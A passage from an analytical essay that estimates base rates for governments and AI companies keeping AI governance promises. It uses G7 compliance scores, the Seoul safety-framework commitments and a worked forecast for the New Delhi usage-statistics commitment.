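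The most serious objection is that the Toronto scores don't include any companies, which made the most exact promises of the AI series. Even formal summit sessions between G7 leaders and private-sector representatives are rare. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts only one before Evian, at Deauville in 2011. Unlike a finance ministry, an AI company might lose customers by keeping a promise that its competitors break, and four AI companies have weakened their promises to pause partly for that or a similar reason.

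Technology also changes faster than most subjects on a G7 agenda. By its deadline, a promise to test "frontier models" may cover quite different systems from those the signatories had in mind. That could make the promise much harder to keep, or pointless. Aid targets have no equivalent problem, although inflation comes closest.

The G7 record seems a reasonable guide to whether governments will keep promises to join a network, support a report or hold discussions, since G7 governments mostly promise each other things like these. For companies' promises, it is useful mainly as a check on extreme forecasts, and the companies' own record, though short, should quickly outweigh it.

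### Rates that researchers have published

Published rates of follow-through on AI promises vary widely because each team of researchers chose a different comparison. Wang and colleagues compared 16 companies on the same White House commitments and found an average of 53%. Using the same commitments for every company is a good way to rank companies, but it is less helpful for forecasting follow-through on a new promise. Their average also doesn't distinguish promises that companies broke from promises they kept without documenting it. They recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that outsiders can verify, which would improve the next estimate.

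The Toronto researchers compare follow-through on AI with follow-through on other G7 subjects. Their average rate is 92% for four promises on AI alone, but *G7 France: The Évian Summit* reports 74% for 22 promises on AI, quantum and other digital subjects. The rate is therefore 18 points lower when they use the broader category.

Two counts of the same promise can differ even more. ITU reports a tally of the Seoul commitments in which six of 16 companies (38%) had fully met them, while ten (63%) had published some kind of safety framework by the deadline. A forecaster could defend any base rate for AI promises from 38% to 92%.

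### One promise, four questions

Much of this disagreement disappears once forecasters write down exactly which event they are forecasting. In the Paris Declaration, governments promised to offer channels for whistleblowers. A forecaster could ask at least four questions about that promise, each with its own base rate.

| Type of question | Example | Starting rate | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
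| Some consistent action by one signatory | Will Canada take any step towards a channel? | 94% | Kananaskis scores of +1 or 0 |
| Full compliance by one signatory | Will Canada open a secure and confidential channel? | 66% | Kananaskis scores of +1 |
| Full compliance by all signatories | Will all nine governments open one? | 20% | Kananaskis promises with eight scores of +1 |
| A measured target met by a set date | If governments promise to answer every report within 30 days by 2028, will Canada do so? | About 40% | Older promises with numbers or dates |

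The 40% is a rough figure based on three records. At most about half of the economic promises of 1975 to 1989 were fully met. Four of the nine G8 members met their main aid target after Gleneagles, and at most ten of 24 jurisdictions required central clearing of derivatives by the 2012 deadline. These rates are for individual governments. The chance of meeting a collective target, such as the $50 billion rise in aid, should be lower, because a shortfall by one large member can make the whole group miss it.

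The 20% also needs adjusting for the size of the group, because it comes from a group of eight rich and experienced members. Nine governments that include Bahrain and Sierra Leone would probably do a little worse, and the 88 countries and organisations behind the New Delhi declaration would almost never all comply with a demanding commitment.

### A promise that is still open

The New Delhi declaration cannot serve as a worked example because it contains no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes. But companies made a separate promise at the same summit, on 19 February 2026, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, they agreed to publish, by the next AI summit, "anonymized, aggregated insights" on how people use AI. The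 consultancy names eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

It is a good candidate for forecasting because it has a deadline and an observable result. The promises in the Paris Declaration are more important, but they have no deadlines, so a forecaster would have to invent them.

Accounts of the New Delhi wording differ. Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026) describes "statistical insights" that companies could share directly or through international collaborations. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* records that the Indian minister announced two commitments and then outlined four, with some repetition. If a forecaster asked only whether companies will "keep their New Delhi promise", two careful readers could correctly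 give opposite answers in June 2027.

### Writing a rule that is stricter than the scores

Forecasters settle such disputes in advance with a resolution rule, a written test that determines whether the event happened. For this promise, it could read:

> The answer for a company is "yes" if, between 20 February 2026 and 20 June 2027, it publishes a free document with statistics on how people or organisations use its AI products. The statistics must come from the company's own usage records and cover at least one month after 19 February 2026. Totals of users, downloads or revenue are not enough. A joint publication counts for each company it names as a source of data. If nobody has found such a document by 31 July 2027, the answer is "no".

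Most of these conditions close gaps in Toronto's method. That method lets a government earn full marks by continuing old work, so the rule requires data from after the promise. The analysts counted accessibility works and support for survivors of violence toward Canada's promise on quantum jobs, so the rule specifies what the statistics must cover. It excludes total user numbers, which companies already announce for marketing. It also gives no half-credit, though a separate question could cover partial compliance.

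The rule uses a fixed date instead of "the next summit" because summit dates can change. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) gives the dates of the Geneva summit as 21 and 22 June 2027, and the question closes on 20 June, the day before it starts.

Companies that pool their data through an international organisation that doesn't name them would fail under this strict rule, even though they had kept the promise as Kumar describes it. That seems acceptable, because otherwise a company could claim credit for a report it may not have contributed to. Anyone who disagrees can change the rule's wording, but only before the evidence comes in.

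It is also worth testing a rule on an old promise before using it on a new one. Two people could separately apply a similar rule to the 16 Seoul signatories and compare their answers. If they disagree on as many as a quarter, as Wang's scorers did, the forecaster should rewrite the rule.

A strict rule doesn't always give a harsher result than the Toronto scores. For example, the G7 would have passed a rule that required only that it publish its minerals roadmap on time.

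### From a starting rate to an updated one

The question for each company is the second type in the table, full compliance by one signatory, so the forecast starts at 66%. A beta distribution is a convenient way to write down how uncertain that rate is. It has two parameters, a and b, which behave like counts of past successes and failures. Its average is a ÷ (a + b), and a larger total expresses more confidence. After k successes in n new cases, the average becomes:

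(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

The 66% comes from 160 scores. Counting each score as a full case would give Beta(106, 54), which has a standard deviation of less than 4 points. That is far too narrow, since the scores concern governments, cover only 20 promises and come from analysts with a lenient method. Counting the whole record as only ten cases gives a starting distribution of Beta(6.6, 3.4), which still has an average of 66% but has a standard deviation of 14 points.

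The closest AI precedent is the companies' promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. There, too, companies promised to publish a document by the next summit. Ten of 16 did, if xAI's draft counts, so the updated rate is:

(6.6 + 10) ÷ (10 + 16) = 16.6 ÷ 26 = 64%

The 16 companies are not fully independent cases, since they all responded to the same promise and watched one another. Counting them more cautiously, as five successes in eight cases, also gives 64%.

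Other AI outcomes are less suitable. Governments clearly kept three of the five AI summit promises that are old enough to judge, and adding those would give 63%. Rudolph and MacKellar gave seven of eight G7 members full marks for a 2024 promise about AI and equal opportunities at work, but that is again a promise by governments. Six of eight members earned full marks on each of the two AI promises from Kananaskis, but the 66% already includes those scores, so adding them would count them twice. A forecaster could instead start from the 79% rate for the 2024 promise and the two Kananaskis promises combined (19 full marks out of 24), and the updated rate would then be 69%.

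A bigger concern is that the 66% comes from a more lenient test than the resolution rule. If a quarter of the 106 full marks would fail under a rule this strict, the starting rate would be 50% and the updated rate would fall to 58%. The quarter is a guess, but a forecaster could estimate the actual share by rescoring a few of the Kananaskis promises under strict rules.

### How much the weight matters

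The choice of ten cases is arbitrary, so the next table shows the calculation with other weights and with three readings of the Seoul record.

| Weight of the G7 record | 6 of 16 companies fully met the Seoul promise | 10 of 16 published a framework | 7 of 7 that also signed in New Delhi published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 44% | 63% | 86% |
| 10 cases | 48% | 64% | 80% |
| 20 cases | 53% | 64% | 75% |
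| 50 cases | 59% | 65% | 70% |

The weight hardly changes the forecast in the middle column, because the G7 rate and the Seoul rate are almost equal there. In the outer columns, it changes the forecast by about 15 points. At the chosen weight of ten, how the Seoul record is read changes the forecast by 32 points, so it is more useful to debate which cases to count than what weight to use.

The first reading is too strict for this question because it includes the quality of a company's risk thresholds, and the New Delhi promise has no comparable requirement.

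For seven of the eleven New Delhi companies, the last column's 80% is probably a better estimate than the middle column's 64%. These seven had also signed in Seoul, and METR lists a framework from every one of them. The Seoul signatories that published nothing, such as Mistral and Zhipu, did not sign in New Delhi. The other four companies are Indian developers with no Seoul record. They are smaller and have less usage data and fewer people to analyse it. If their chance of following through is about 40%, the average for all eleven is 65%, almost the same as the middle column.

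### Adjusting for wording, monitoring and politics

A forecaster can make the remaining adjustments by multiplying the odds, which are 16.6 to 9.4, or 1.77.

Toronto's regressions associate a specific date with 40% lower odds of full compliance. Applying that reduction here would be a mistake, because the Seoul promise had the same kind of deadline and the data already reflect its effect. It matters more that the New Delhi promise requires little. Two days before it, Smith and Crampton (2026) cited usage figures from the latest edition of Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published studies of how people use their chatbots in 2025. At least three of the eleven companies therefore only had to continue what they were already doing. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 to account for this seems about right.

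The low ambition was apparent at the time. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people urgently raised risks from child safety to loss of control in the corridors, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". If all eleven companies publish their statistics, that will be very little evidence of whether they would keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

Monitoring is probably not a reason to adjust a forecast of follow-through. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, which is voluntary and was under revision in March 2026. The Partnership on AI also plans to track summit commitments. Either might remind a company of a commitment it had forgotten, but the Financial Stability Board's much heavier scrutiny did little to move reluctant governments.

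An election matters less for a company's promise on usage statistics than for a government's promise. The nearest equivalent is the change of summit host from India to Switzerland. India promoted the promise as an achievement of its summit, and Switzerland has less reason to ask about it in Geneva. Multiplying the odds by 0.9 allows for some loss of attention.

The adjusted odds are 1.77 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.4, which is a probability of 70%. The forecast is therefore that seven or eight of the eleven companies will publish statistics that satisfy the rule. The multipliers are judgements, and the 1.5 matters most. Removing it lowers the probability to 61%, and raising it to 2 gives 76%. Starting from 50%, to correct for the lenient scores, would give 65%.

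The 70% is an average across the eleven companies, and a forecaster shouldn't apply it to a company whose record can be looked up. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are close to certain to qualify if they keep publishing as before. If each has a 97% chance, the average for the other eight has to be about 60%. A forecaster working in December 2026 should also check which of the eleven have already published a qualifying document, because one is enough to settle the question for that company.

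The chance that all eleven will publish is much lower. If their outcomes were independent, with three having a 97% chance of publishing and eight a 60% chance, it would be 1.5%. But results on a single promise tend to be correlated, as they were at Kananaskis, and this promise is fairly easy for all eleven to keep, so a forecast of 5–10% seems reasonable.
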